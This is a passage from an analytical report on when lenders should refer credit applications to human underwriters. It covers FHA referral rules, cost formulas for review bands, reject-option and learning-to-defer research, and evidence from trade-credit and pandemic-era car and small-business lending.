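The FHA (2019) told lenders on 14 March 2019 that removing the 2013 rule had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured. The average credit score had fallen to 670 in the 2018 fiscal year, the lowest since 2008, and almost a quarter of house-purchase loans had debt ratios above 50 per cent. This concern is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings, because it was about the mix of loans, and the FHA did not claim that underwriters judged individual cases better than the algorithm.

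From 18 March 2019, TOTAL referred more applications that combined several risks. The FHA did not resume referring everyone with a score below 620 and a debt ratio above 43 per cent, nor did it publish the combinations that would trigger a referral. RealTrends (2019), a trade publication, cites an FHA official's reported estimate that the change would affect 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year. The FHA insured more than 990,000 ordinary mortgages in the 2019 fiscal year, according to HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2019* (2019), so the change would affect 4 or 5 per cent of them. Gao and colleagues note that it had only a small effect on loan volume in the group the 2013 rule had covered.

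The 2019 approach still appears to be in force in late 2026. HUD continues to describe "Accept" and "Refer" without giving thresholds. It has been loosening other FHA rules, with 150 actions on the single-family programme since the start of 2025, according to *HUD continues FHA single-family streamlining with 14 new policy changes* (Souza, 2026). The June 2026 changes Souza describes concern matters such as appraisal reviews and home repair loans, not referral.

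Lenders can add stricter rules of their own, which may turn a referral into a decline. FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026), one lender's rules from January 2026, allow scores from 580 to 619 with debt ratios of up to 55 per cent if the automated system approves the loan, which suggests that TOTAL no longer refers everyone covered by the 2013 rule. For manual underwriting, however, the lender requires a score of at least 620, so it would decline an applicant with a score of 600 whom TOTAL refers. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019), analysts had already said that many of the loans TOTAL flagged for manual underwriting would probably never get FHA insurance.

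### What review replaced

The most important difference between the two cases is who made the decision when there was no review. At the European bank, a loan officer whose pay rose with lending decided. Software sorted the applications, but it declined fewer than 1 in 100 and approved none by itself. At the FHA, an algorithm approved the loans. A sceptical reviewer on a salary may greatly improve on the decisions of a loan officer paid to lend more, but an underwriter adds little to a reasonable model. The car-loan experiment fits this pattern, because a model did better than underwriters who earned commission.

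Defaults halved when risk managers reviewed loans, but review by FHA underwriters made no detectable difference to delinquency. Better information does not seem to explain this, because the FHA underwriters collected more documents than the algorithm used, while the risk managers mostly read what the loan officer had already seen. The risk managers had different incentives from the loan officers, and they also caught mistakes such as the double-counted rent.

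FHA lenders already had reasons to be careful. In 2013, servicing a loan in serious arrears cost them an average of $2,357 a year, compared with $156 for one in good standing, according to figures that Gao and colleagues quote. This probably made them less eager to lend, leaving reviewers less to correct.

In Berg's study, the bank might have made this improvement without people by having the software decline ratings 6 to 8 at high loan-to-value ratios, which would also have saved the cost of reviewing them. But the loans risk managers approved there look worth making. Their default rates of 2.5 to 4.8 per cent over two years imply annual losses of about 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, using the same recovery rate as before, compared with a margin of about 1 per cent. On these rough figures, human review did better than automatic decline would have, unless the reviews were expensive. A better model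 might have found the same good loans, but Berg had no such model to test.

### Fear of penalties

Part of the growth in FHA lending may have come from lenders' lower legal exposure rather than from how risk was judged. When an FHA-insured loan defaults, the agency can examine how the lender underwrote it and hold the lender liable for mistakes. The US government also sued lenders over delinquent loans under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for public money. An underwriter who approved a low-score applicant by hand had to be able to defend that decision years later. An "Accept" from the FHA's own algorithm gave the lender some protection, though it still had to follow the FHA's other rules.

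Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing banks with other mortgage lenders, which they expected to worry less about regulators. Lending to low-score borrowers rose by 16 per cent at banks and 11 per cent at the others. This fits the idea that fear of regulators had held lending back, but it is only indirect evidence because banks differ from other lenders in many ways. That fear also can't explain why delinquency stayed level. If underwriters had been keeping out the worst risks, the extra loans should have performed worse than earlier loans with similar scores and debts, whatever the lenders' motive for making them.

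The European risk managers were also blamed for defaults, but they were expected to accept a certain share of applications, which gave them a reason to approve some borderline ones. FHA lenders faced no such expectation, and could avoid trouble by declining referred applicants or not taking them on at all. They may have less to fear now, because HUD was reducing its use of the False Claims Act against FHA lenders by March 2019, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. A referral could therefore affect an FHA applicant differently today than it did before 2016.

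### Applicants who did not get a loan

Berg's data include the rejected applications, but the bank could observe defaults only on loans it made. The 10 or 15 per cent default rate for rejected applicants is therefore inferred from those loans. Many of these applicants may have borrowed from another bank and repaid.

Gao and colleagues have less information on applications, because the public records do not give credit scores or debt ratios. But they can see how loans performed after August 2016, when lenders began lending to people they would previously have turned away. A study of a rule being added can't show this. Lending to borrowers with low scores and high debt ratios more than doubled, so the group's delinquency rate should have risen clearly if the new borrowers had been much worse risks. About 14 per cent of loans in this group became delinquent within two years, so most of the people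 whom the old rule had kept out were probably able to keep up their payments for at least that long.

No one can tell how many of these borrowers an underwriter would have declined. Some would have borrowed less to stay below the 43 per cent line, and others would not have applied or would have given up during the weeks that manual underwriting took.

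## Setting the cut-offs between approval, review and decline

A lender that keeps human review has to decide where the review band begins and ends. Edelman describes how lenders commonly place it around the cut-off, where the model's prediction is least clear. Reviewing these applications is justified only if the underwriter can tell good payers from future defaulters well enough to cover the cost of the review and of any mistakes.

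### The break-even point without review

Let *M* be the lender's profit on a loan that the borrower repays, *L* its loss on a loan that defaults, and *p* the applicant's default probability. Approving the applicant earns an expected profit of (1 − *p*)*M* − *pL*, and declining earns nothing. With no underwriters, the lender should therefore approve when

*p* < *M* / (*M* + *L*)

If a repaid loan earns the lender $600 and a default costs it $5,400, the cut-off is a default probability of 600 ÷ (600 + 5,400), or 10 per cent. Out of 100 applicants with this probability, the 90 expected to repay would earn the lender $54,000 and the 10 expected to default would lose it the same amount.

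*M* and *L* differ between loans. If the lender could recover more of its money by selling the borrower's car, so that a default cost only $1,800, it could approve applicants with up to a 25 per cent chance of default. Lenders that charge riskier borrowers more also earn a different *M* at each score. Edelman recommends that these lenders calculate profit and loss separately for each score band, and suspects that underwriters may be unable to allow for the higher price.

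### Adding an underwriter

Now suppose the lender can refer an applicant at a cost of *c*. The underwriter approves a share *g* of good payers and a share *b* of future defaulters. The expected profit from referral is

*g*(1 − *p*)*M* − *bpL* − *c*

Compared with automatic approval, review avoids the loss on the defaulters the underwriter catches, but it gives up the profit on good payers the underwriter wrongly declines. It is better than automatic approval when

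*p* > ((1 − *g*)*M* + *c*) / ((1 − *g*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*L*)

Compared with automatic decline, review gains the good payers whom the underwriter approves, along with some defaulters. It is better than automatic decline when

*p* < (*gM* − *c*) / (*gM* + *bL*)

The review band runs from the first value to the second. If an underwriter approves 85 per cent of good payers and 55 per cent of future defaulters, and each review costs $20, the lower limit is (90 + 20) ÷ (90 + 2,430), about 4.4 per cent, and the upper limit is (510 − 20) ÷ (510 + 2,970), about 14.1 per cent. For an applicant with a 7 per cent chance of default, the expected profit is $180 from automatic approval and $246 from review. At 2 per cent, it is $480 from approval and $420 from review, because there are few defaulters to catch and the underwriter still turns away 15 per cent of good payers.

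The band changes a great deal with the underwriter's skill and the cost of review:

| Good payers approved (*g*) | Future defaulters approved (*b*) | Cost of a review (*c*) | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 55% | $20 | 4.4% to 14.1% |
| 85% | 55% | $60 | 6.0% to 12.9% |
| 85% | 75% | $20 | 7.6% to 10.7% |
| 85% | 75% | $60 | none |
| 100% | 0% | $20 | 0.4% to 96.7% |

Setting *p* to the single cut-off of 10 per cent shows when a band exists at all. Approving and declining are equally good there, and review beats both only if

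*c* < (*g* − *b*) × *ML* / (*M* + *L*)

In this example, *ML* / (*M* + *L*) is $540, so a review is worth at most $162 if the underwriter approves 55 per cent of defaulters, and at most $54 if the underwriter approves 75 per cent of them. However uncertain the model's prediction is, a review is worth nothing if the underwriter approves the same share of good payers and defaulters.

If underwriters were perfect, it would be worth paying $20 a review to check nearly every applicant. This matters because research on referral often assumes perfect reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) makes this assumption and shows that, if the model's probabilities are accurate and the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases closest to 50 per cent. In lending, a default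 costs much more than a lost good payer, so in the example above even a perfect underwriter would be most useful for applicants with a default probability near 10 per cent, and a real one may be most useful at a different probability.

### Skill that varies with the score

The formulas assume that *g* and *b* are the same for every applicant. Suppose instead that among applicants with a 10 per cent probability of default, an underwriter approves 85 per cent of good payers and 83 per cent of defaulters, because the two have similar documents. Among applicants with a 6 per cent probability, the same underwriter approves 95 per cent of good payers but only 45 per cent of defaulters, perhaps because many of these defaulters overstated their income and a call to the employer reveals it. A $20 review then loses about $9 per applicant in the first group and gains $130 in the second, so the lender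 should refer the safer group and decide the borderline one automatically.

Edelman's table of applications from 2000 gives an idea of how underwriters' skill might vary in practice. The accounts they accepted and an assumed default probability for each score band give a rough *g* and *b*. The last column below shows the gain from the underwriters' decisions over the better of approving or declining the whole band, before the cost of review. The gain is in multiples of the profit on one good account, again assuming that one bad account loses as much as five good ones earn.

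| Credit score | Default probability (assumed) | Good payers approved | Defaulters approved | Gain per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205–209 | 27.0% | 55% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 210–219 | 23.6% | 72% | 40% | 8.2 |
| 220–229 | 17.7% | 78% | 52% | 18.1 |
| 230–239 | 13.0% | 84% | 68% | 6.6 |
| 240–249 | 9.4% | 98% | 97% | −0.7 |
| 250 and above | 4.1% | 98% | 97% | −1.5 |

The lender's actual cut-off was 205, but review helped very little just above it. The underwriters declined 71 per cent of the defaulters there and 45 per cent of the good payers, which was hardly better than declining everyone. Review was most useful between 220 and 229, where the probability of default was close to the break-even level of 16.7 per cent. From 240 upwards, it was slightly worse than automatic approval.

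These results depend heavily on what a default costs. If the loss on a bad account equalled the profit on only 2.7 good ones, the break-even point would be 27 per cent and review would be most valuable at 205–209. Edelman also assumed the default probabilities, and the table includes applications that underwriters may never have assessed for risk, so it illustrates the method but does not prove where these underwriters were skilled.

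*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese small-business lender that had no review band. Since mid-2023 its loan officers have decided every application, after reading a model's recommendation and holding an online meeting of about 30 minutes. The model uses boosted decision trees and more than 20,000 variables. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the model's recommendations lowered profit by an average of about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, and the median effect was close to zero.

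The officers' effect on profit varied widely. They raised it in 52 per cent of cases, and the middle half of the results spanned more than 6 percentage points. They tended to add more profit when they recorded soft information, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. A lender that could predict which applications would benefit from review might therefore gain from referring only those. But Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans, so their calculation leaves out any losses the officers avoided by turning down bad loans.

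### Reading the cut-offs off past default rates

Many lenders start from a chart of past default rates at each score. According to the FDIC, management weighs the extra revenue from approving more applicants against the cost of the extra bad accounts, and some banks also set a band of scores for judgmental review. A hypothetical lender's chart might show default rates of 3 per cent at scores of 700–719, 5 per cent at 680–699, 9 per cent at 660–679, 13 per cent at 640–659 and 18 per cent at 620–639. If the lender reviews applicants whose default risk is between 4.4 and 14.1 per cent, it would send those scoring 640 to 699 to an underwriter.

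The lender has to look at the default rate of each additional group it approves, not just the average. Suppose it wants an overall default rate below 5 per cent, and approves 900 applicants with a default rate of 3 per cent and 100 with a rate of 20 per cent. It meets the target, with 47 defaults. But if each repaid loan earns $600 and each default loses $5,400, the riskier 100 lose it $60,000. The FDIC describes moving the cut-off score to maintain a target loss rate as one of the most common responses to a deteriorating model, and often the easiest. This works only if the target takes into account the profit or loss on the lowest-scoring applicants approved.

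Charts can also mislead within the review band, because they show repayment only for applicants whom underwriters approved. In Edelman's data, about 16 per cent of the accepted accounts at 205–209 went bad, leaving out those that ended up neither good nor bad, while the assumed default probability for all applicants in the band was 27 per cent. The accepted accounts did better because underwriters had picked them. A lender that saw only the 16 per cent figure, which is just below the break-even point of 16.7 per cent, might wrongly conclude that it could approve the whole band automatically. Edelman has seen lenders consider lowering their cut-off because low-side overrides had performed well, and thinks that such results justify at most a short, narrow experiment.

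Better statistics can reduce this problem but can't fully replace the missing outcomes. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods for training and evaluating credit models when lenders have repayment records only for accepted clients.

A chart may also be based on the wrong borrowers or the wrong period. In the FDIC's calibration example, the rate on the credit bureau's chart was 5 per cent, but the bank's true rate was 25 per cent. With the figures used here, a lender that trusted the chart would refer these applicants when it should decline them, and would lose an average of $380 on each. The FDIC warns that cut-offs also become less predictive as the economy changes, the population shifts or the lender enters new markets. The risk is greatest for applicants just on the approval side of the review band, because no one reviews them before the lender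 approves the loan.

### Limited staff and applicants who leave

The formulas may produce a band with more applications than the underwriters can handle. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* distinguishes between systems that set a cost for each case the model leaves undecided and systems that fix the share of cases it must decide. A lender can move from the first approach to the second by raising *c* until its staff can handle the band. With the better underwriter in the example, raising *c* from $20 to $100 narrows the band from 4.4–14.1 per cent to 7.5–11.8 per cent. If *c* has to rise to $100, one more review at the edge of the band would bring in about $100, so the lender would gain about $80 per review by hiring someone to do them at $20 each.

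Where skill varies, the lender can rank applications by the expected gain from review and refer as many as staff can handle. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (2026) uses such a ranking so that the share of cases referred can change without retraining the part of the system that selects them. In Edelman's table, scores of 220–229 would come first, followed by 210–219 and 230–239. These three bands contain 26 per cent of all applications. All three are worth reviewing if 100 reviews cost as much as the profit on three good accounts, but only the 220–229 band is worth reviewing if they cost as much as the profit on ten.

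Capacity also changes from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of systems that pass questions from a language model to busy experts, treats the burden of a referral as dependent on the current workload. For a lender, this would mean a narrower band on days with a long queue. Reviews may also be less accurate when staff are busy, which would be another reason to narrow the band. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less to profit during peak hours, although the effect was small. Lenders with several underwriters also have to decide who gets which case, since the best one can't take them all. Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of cases together, subject to a limit on each person's workload.

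Delay also costs the lender money if good applicants go elsewhere. Suppose 10 per cent of the good payers whom the underwriter would have approved take another lender's offer while they wait, but the future defaulters all stay because they have fewer alternatives. In the example, this lowers *g* from 0.85 to 0.765 and narrows the band to between 6.3 and 12.8 per cent. Edelman adds that a fast decision may get applicants to commit before they shop around, and that some may pay a little more for it. The right adjustment depends on the length of the wait. The European bank's risk managers usually took a day or two, which probably drove away fewer applicants than the several weeks that manual underwriting of an FHA loan could take.

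### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of a band in which a machine should not decide comes from outside lending. C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that recognise written characters, set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Researchers call it the reject option, where "reject" means leaving a case undecided, not declining an applicant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for leaving a case undecided, the machine should leave the case undecided whenever the probability of either class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it decides only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The lending formulas reduce to this rule if *M* and *L* both equal 1 and the underwriter is perfect.

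Chow assumed that the machine had the exact probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that his rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate whenever the probabilities are estimates. Lenders only have estimates, so they should treat the cut-offs from the formulas as a starting point and check them against recent results.

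Research on "three-way decisions" derives similar cut-offs from a table of losses for approving, deferring and rejecting each type of applicant. In a credit example in the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026), the lender approves applicants who are at least 94.7 per cent likely to be creditworthy, rejects those at 28.6 per cent or less, and reviews the others, whose probability of default is between 5.3 and 71.4 per cent. Such a wide band makes sense only if reviewers rarely approve a defaulter or defaults cost little. *Credit scoring using three-way decisions with probabilistic rough sets* (Maldonado, Peters and Weber, 2020) applies the approach to more than 7,000 loan applications from very small businesses in Chile. The method decides the clear cases first and gathers further information, at extra cost, only for the rest.

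Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to referral, whoever does the review. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes account of the human's decisions. The developer trains the system on past cases for which the true outcome and the human's decision are known. Training penalises the model's mistakes on the cases it decides and the human's mistakes on the cases it refers, plus any cost of referral. The system therefore learns to refer the kinds of case that the human handles better, whatever their score. In lending terms, it learns how *g* and *b* vary between applicants. Some versions train the model together with the referral rule, so that the model can concentrate on the cases people judge badly.

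Recent work on credit data has mostly tested simpler forms of referral. Xu, Kou and Ergu (2025), in *Profit-based uncertainty estimation with application to credit scoring*, measure how much the uncertainty in a neural network's prediction makes profit uncertain, and use this measure to choose which cases to set aside. This is useful because uncertainty about an applicant's default probability doesn't always affect the decision. If the break-even point is 10 per cent, a lender would approve the applicant at either 1 or 3 per cent, but would approve at 8 per cent and decline at 12. Their system increased the model's profit more than existing methods did on several standard credit datasets. A lender's total profit would also depend on what underwriters did with the cases set aside.

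*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) describes a system designed to rely less on accurate probabilities. The system gives each case a set of plausible outcomes, and refers the case if the set contains both "default" and "repay", or neither. One of the paper's 15 datasets covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, of whom 22 per cent defaulted. The target was for the outcome sets to include the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers calibrated the system on all customers together, the sets included the true outcome for only 58 per cent of defaulters. Calibrating it separately for defaulters and good payers raised that figure to 90 per cent, which supports the case for separate thresholds.

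Singh and colleagues assumed that a missed default costs ten times as much as turning away a good payer, and a review half as much as turning one away. On the Taiwanese data, referral to a perfect reviewer cut expected costs by 13.6 per cent compared with a single cut-off. Across all the datasets, referral saved money only when reviewers' error rate was below 18 per cent. The formula for the highest worthwhile *c* gives a similar limit of about 22 per cent, if reviewers make both kinds of mistake equally often. In the earlier example, a review costing half of *M* would be $300, but review by the underwriter who approves 55 per cent of defaulters is worth at most $162.

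Most of these tests don't use real underwriters. Alves and colleagues used simulated experts to detect fraud, and *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset of bank-account applications for testing such systems, also uses simulated reviewers. To train a system on its own underwriters, a lender would need their decisions on many kinds of application, including those its software now decides alone. It would also need to know which declined applicants would have repaid.

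## Which other applications to refer, and when to refer more

A middling score is only one reason to refer an application. A payslip may contradict the stated income, the credit report may be nearly empty, or a declined applicant may ask the lender to look again. Underwriters are more useful in some of these cases than in others, and some become much more common in a crisis.

### Known risks and poorly known risks

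Suppose two applicants each have a default probability of 10 per cent. The model's training data include thousands of borrowers like the first, and 10 per cent of them defaulted. Whether the first applicant defaults will probably depend on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that an underwriter can't foresee either. The second applicant has almost no credit record, so the 10 per cent is an average over very different people. Half of them might have secure jobs and a 2 per cent chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and an 18 per cent chance. A call to the employer would show which half the applicant is in.

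With the earlier figures of $600 earned on a repaid loan and $5,400 lost on a default, the lender breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of default, so without a review it can expect no gain from either applicant. Calling the employers of people with almost no credit record would let the lender approve only those in secure jobs, earning an average of $480 on each approved loan, or $240 per call, before the cost of calling. Calls about people whose risk the model already predicts well would probably be worth much less.

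Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty due to missing knowledge "epistemic". An underwriter can more plausibly reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only if they can get the missing facts. The subprime car experiment doesn't separate the two kinds, because its measure of complexity also includes loans whose high risk is well known.

### Reasons to refer other than the score

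According to Khoei, car lenders refer applications when the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or when the data are incomplete or inconsistent.

Applications with conflicting or missing data are the easiest to justify referring, because someone can usually find the correct information. If a phone call clears up a mismatch, the lender can run the model again, and the reviewer may not have to judge the risk. The call is worth making only if the answer could change the decision. An applicant who qualifies on the lower of two conflicting incomes may not need a review, unless the conflict suggests fraud.

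People with thin credit files, such as young adults and recent immigrants, have few past loans for a model to use. An underwriter can ask them for rent records or bank statements. If these predict repayment, the lender can collect them from everyone and add them to the model. Fewer applicants with thin files will then need a review.

An applicant with a long credit record can still be unlike anyone in the training data. A model trained on salaried employees will produce a default probability for a touring musician, with no sign that it is little more than a guess. Lenders can look for such cases by measuring how far an application lies from past ones, or by training several models on different samples of past borrowers and comparing their estimates. If the estimates for one applicant run from 3 to 25 per cent, the lender knows little about that applicant's risk. Machine-learning researchers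 call leaving these cases undecided "novelty rejection". A lender entering a new market will have many such cases, but its underwriters may also lack experience of that market.

The argument for reviewing large loans is that more money is at stake. In the earlier example, a review by the underwriter who approves 75 per cent of defaulters was worth at most $54. On a loan ten times as large, with profit and loss in proportion, the same review could be worth up to $540, even though the larger size doesn't make the underwriter any better at judging the loan.

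Lenders make policy exceptions because fixed rules can't account for every applicant's circumstances. A lender that requires two years in the current job might sensibly accept a nurse who has just moved from one hospital to another. The underwriter needs to know what the rule is for, and can't waive one that the law imposes. If a lender often grants the same exception and those loans perform well, it should probably change the rule.

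An applicant who appeals may know something the lender doesn't, such as that a debt on the credit report has been paid off. Suppose a lender declines 100 people, each with a 15 per cent probability of default, and 20 of them appeal with new evidence. If only 1 of the 20 would default, approving them all earns $6,000 before the cost of review. But if the 20 appealed only because they needed the money most, and 3 would default, approving them all loses $6,000. The lender should therefore ask for new facts and not treat persistence as a good sign.

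### An experiment with trade credit

The most direct evidence on poorly known borrowers comes from trade credit, in which suppliers let customers pay after delivery. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that used Credit2B, a company that scores business customers. Its model, a neural network introduced in 2017, used financial statements, millions of past trade payments and other data to recommend a credit line for each customer. Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.

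At many suppliers, staff had little freedom to depart from the recommendation, partly because their employers required the Credit2B report in the approval paperwork. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit line, and the report then showed the new figure. Staff were instructed to use the slider to apply their own expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment.

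The system didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers compared what suppliers lent with what the model had recommended. The average gap was about 51 per cent before the experiment, and it grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending did not change detectably. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, moving credit from the safest customers to some with lower scores.

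Costello and colleagues followed payments for two months. They measured the share of credit that went from current to as much as 30 days late, which is a much milder event than default. They also tracked customers' scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model did not use Credit2B's lending data. The table shows changes in the slider group relative to the control group:

| Customers | Credit newly overdue (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
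|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Publicly traded firms | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Firms with few suppliers | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| Firms with many suppliers | +24.9 | −0.8 |

Only the results for all customers and for private firms without social media accounts are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Private firms don't publish financial accounts, and those that are also absent from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn leave very little data for a model to use. Discretion helped with these very opaque firms, but it made no clear difference for private firms with an online presence. A lender choosing what to refer should therefore consider how much data it has on the applicant, rather than assume that every small private firm needs a person's judgement. The very opaque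 group may be smaller now than in 2018, because models can use more kinds of data.

The results were worse where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Overdue credit rose, though the estimate is imprecise, and slightly more loans went to collection agencies. The staff may have knowingly accepted this to win business. Sales orders rose by 68 per cent relative to the control group, but this estimate is also very imprecise, and the data don't show which customers placed the orders. If the extra sales were profitable, discretion could have raised profit even though it worsened credit risk.

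The comparisons between types of customer are less reliable than the overall result because the researchers did not register them in advance. They later used an algorithm to find the customers for whom suppliers departed furthest from the model, and it picked out similar firms. This doesn't show that the departures improved payment among those firms. Suppliers also departed further from the model for newer customers than for long-standing ones, but overdue credit improved about equally for both. That counts against referring applicants just because they are new to the lender.

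### Car loans after the pandemic began

In a sudden crisis, many ordinary applicants stop resembling the training data at the same time. Khoei tests how this affected 179,968 car loans at Nissan and Volkswagen, all to borrowers whose credit scores were within 20 points of a threshold where automation became more common. Before the pandemic, automated and hand-underwritten loans had similar default rates. Afterwards, the default rate of automated loans rose relative to that of hand-underwritten loans, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

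Khoei argues that underwriters adapted faster than the models. Payment pauses and government support had temporarily raised people's credit scores, and underwriters could allow for this, watch for layoffs in the worst-hit industries and lend less against each car. The models could not adjust until new repayment data arrived. The gap narrowed in the third year, which is consistent with lenders updating their models.

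This explanation is plausible, but the 14.3-point figure can't describe typical automated loans, because too few loans defaulted. Across the whole sample, 2.7 per cent defaulted within 36 months. The paper's averages imply a rate of about 4 per cent for loans made before the pandemic and about 1 per cent or less for those made after it began. About 41 per cent of the later loans were automated, so even if every later default had been on an automated loan, fewer than 3 per cent of automated loans would have defaulted.

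Strictly, the 14.3-point estimate applies only to borrowers whose underwriting method depended on which side of a threshold they fell. This group was small. After adjusting for the general rise in automation with credit score, Khoei finds that crossing a threshold made automation only 8.5 percentage points more likely. The corresponding figure in the equation for the pandemic period is 5.6 points. Multiplying 14.3 by these shares gives a difference in defaults across the threshold of 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, about as large as the whole default rate on the later loans. Dividing the measured difference by such small shares also magnifies any error in it 12 to 18 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate runs from about 2.5 to 26 points.

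A difference of this size could arise even if automation had no effect. Before the pandemic, 4.8 per cent of loans just below the thresholds defaulted, compared with 3.5 per cent just above, a gap of 1.3 points. If defaults then fell by three-quarters on both sides, the gap would shrink to about 0.3 points. Loans above the thresholds would seem to have got worse by 1 point relative to those below, although both had improved by the same proportion. Dividing that 1 point by the same small shares gives 12 to 18 points. Khoei's equation adjusts for credit score but assumes that defaults vary with the score in the same way before and after the pandemic began, so it may not remove this effect.

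The same method produces other results that are hard to believe, such as a rise of 57 percentage points in the loan-to-value ratio on automated loans relative to hand-underwritten ones, when the average ratio was 102 per cent. The findings also changed between drafts. In July 2025 Khoei reported that automated loans had done better before the pandemic and that loan terms did not change afterwards. In the September 2025 version, Khoei reported no earlier advantage and large changes in terms.

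Comparing whole companies gives a more believable estimate. At lenders that automated everything, defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that mixed the two methods, and the 12-month results were worst for borrowers with low credit scores. But before the pandemic, the default rate was 2.2 per cent at the fully automated lenders and 8.3 per cent at the mixed lenders. If both rates had halved, the automated lenders would appear to have got worse by about 3 points relative to the mixed lenders. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores, incomes and cars, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all.

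US car-loan defaults fell in 2020 and 2021, even though unemployment jumped. *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026) found that forecasts using economic relationships from before the pandemic overstated two-year defaults by 1 percentage point, or about 25 per cent. The paper counts a loan as in default if it is at least 90 days overdue or has ended in repossession, bankruptcy or a write-off. The forecasts covered total losses rather than individual applicants, but they show that a shock can make a model too pessimistic. Underwriters who tightened terms in 2020 may have avoided some defaults but also lost good business.

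### Online lenders in March 2020

Lenders that rely entirely on models have no underwriters to refer applications to. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a platform that passes applications from small businesses to dozens of such lenders. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), reports that the platform received more than twice as many applications in March 2020 as a year before, and that the average applicant's credit score rose from 652 to 671. Yet the chance of an offer for comparable applicants fell from 48.2 to 14.4 per cent during the month. By the last week of March, the number of loans funded was 80 per cent below February's level.

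The lenders answered applications as quickly as before, so the extra volume had not overwhelmed them. Most kept their terms nearly unchanged and then suddenly stopped lending. The 2025 version attributes this to lenders realising that their models no longer fitted the economy. The earlier version puts more weight on funding. Online lenders depend on investors and credit lines instead of deposits, and this funding shrinks when their existing loans lose value. Those with the riskiest borrowers stopped lending first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants the others had turned down.

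If funding was the main problem, human review would not have kept these lenders going. Banks continued to lend to small businesses, but they had deposits as well as staff who knew their customers, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, a lender without underwriters that stops trusting its model can tighten its rules for everyone or stop lending, but it can't examine the doubtful cases one by one.

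### Signals for widening referral

Most defaults come a year or more after the loan, so lenders need earlier signs that a model has failed. They can watch for changes in the applications. On the platform that Ben-David and colleagues studied, both the number of applicants and their average score rose within weeks, a sign that a different group of people was applying. Lenders can also check whether their data still mean the same thing. During the pandemic, a clean recent payment record might only have meant that the borrower's payments were on hold. A slower but more direct check is to compare the first missed payments on new loans with the model's forecast at each score.

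For some of these signals, changing the cut-offs is a better response than referring more applications. If missed payments double at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, so the lender can approve fewer of them automatically. Referral is more useful when a shock hits some applicants much harder than others with the same score, and an underwriter can find out which ones. In spring 2020, for example, a lender could have referred applicants who worked in restaurants or airlines and asked whether they still had their jobs. That would probably have been a better use of underwriters' time than referring everyone in a wider range of scores.

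A rise in unemployment is a poor trigger by itself for referring more applications. Fritsch and Prescott estimate that a 1-point rise increased the risk of default on a car loan by 16 per cent in 2006 but by only 3 per cent after 2020. Because models can also come to overestimate risk, some of the extra reviews should go to applicants whom the software would now decline.

Updating models faster could reduce the need for human review. Canals-Cerda (2026) argues in *Model Risk Under CECL* that lenders can build and re-estimate models of loan losses quickly, even for portfolios of tens of millions of loans, and recommends preparing the models for new shocks. But a re-estimated model still needs some repayment data from the new conditions. In the first months, a call to an employer may be the only source of up-to-date information.

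### Whether staff can absorb more referrals

A crisis can increase both the number of applications and the share a lender wants to refer. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and refers 20 per cent, or 2,000. If applications double, as they did on the small-business platform, and the lender starts referring 30 per cent, its underwriters must review 6,000. Few lenders could triple their review capacity in weeks. Khoei describes chronic staff shortages in car lending, and even experienced recruits need time to learn a lender's policies and dealers.

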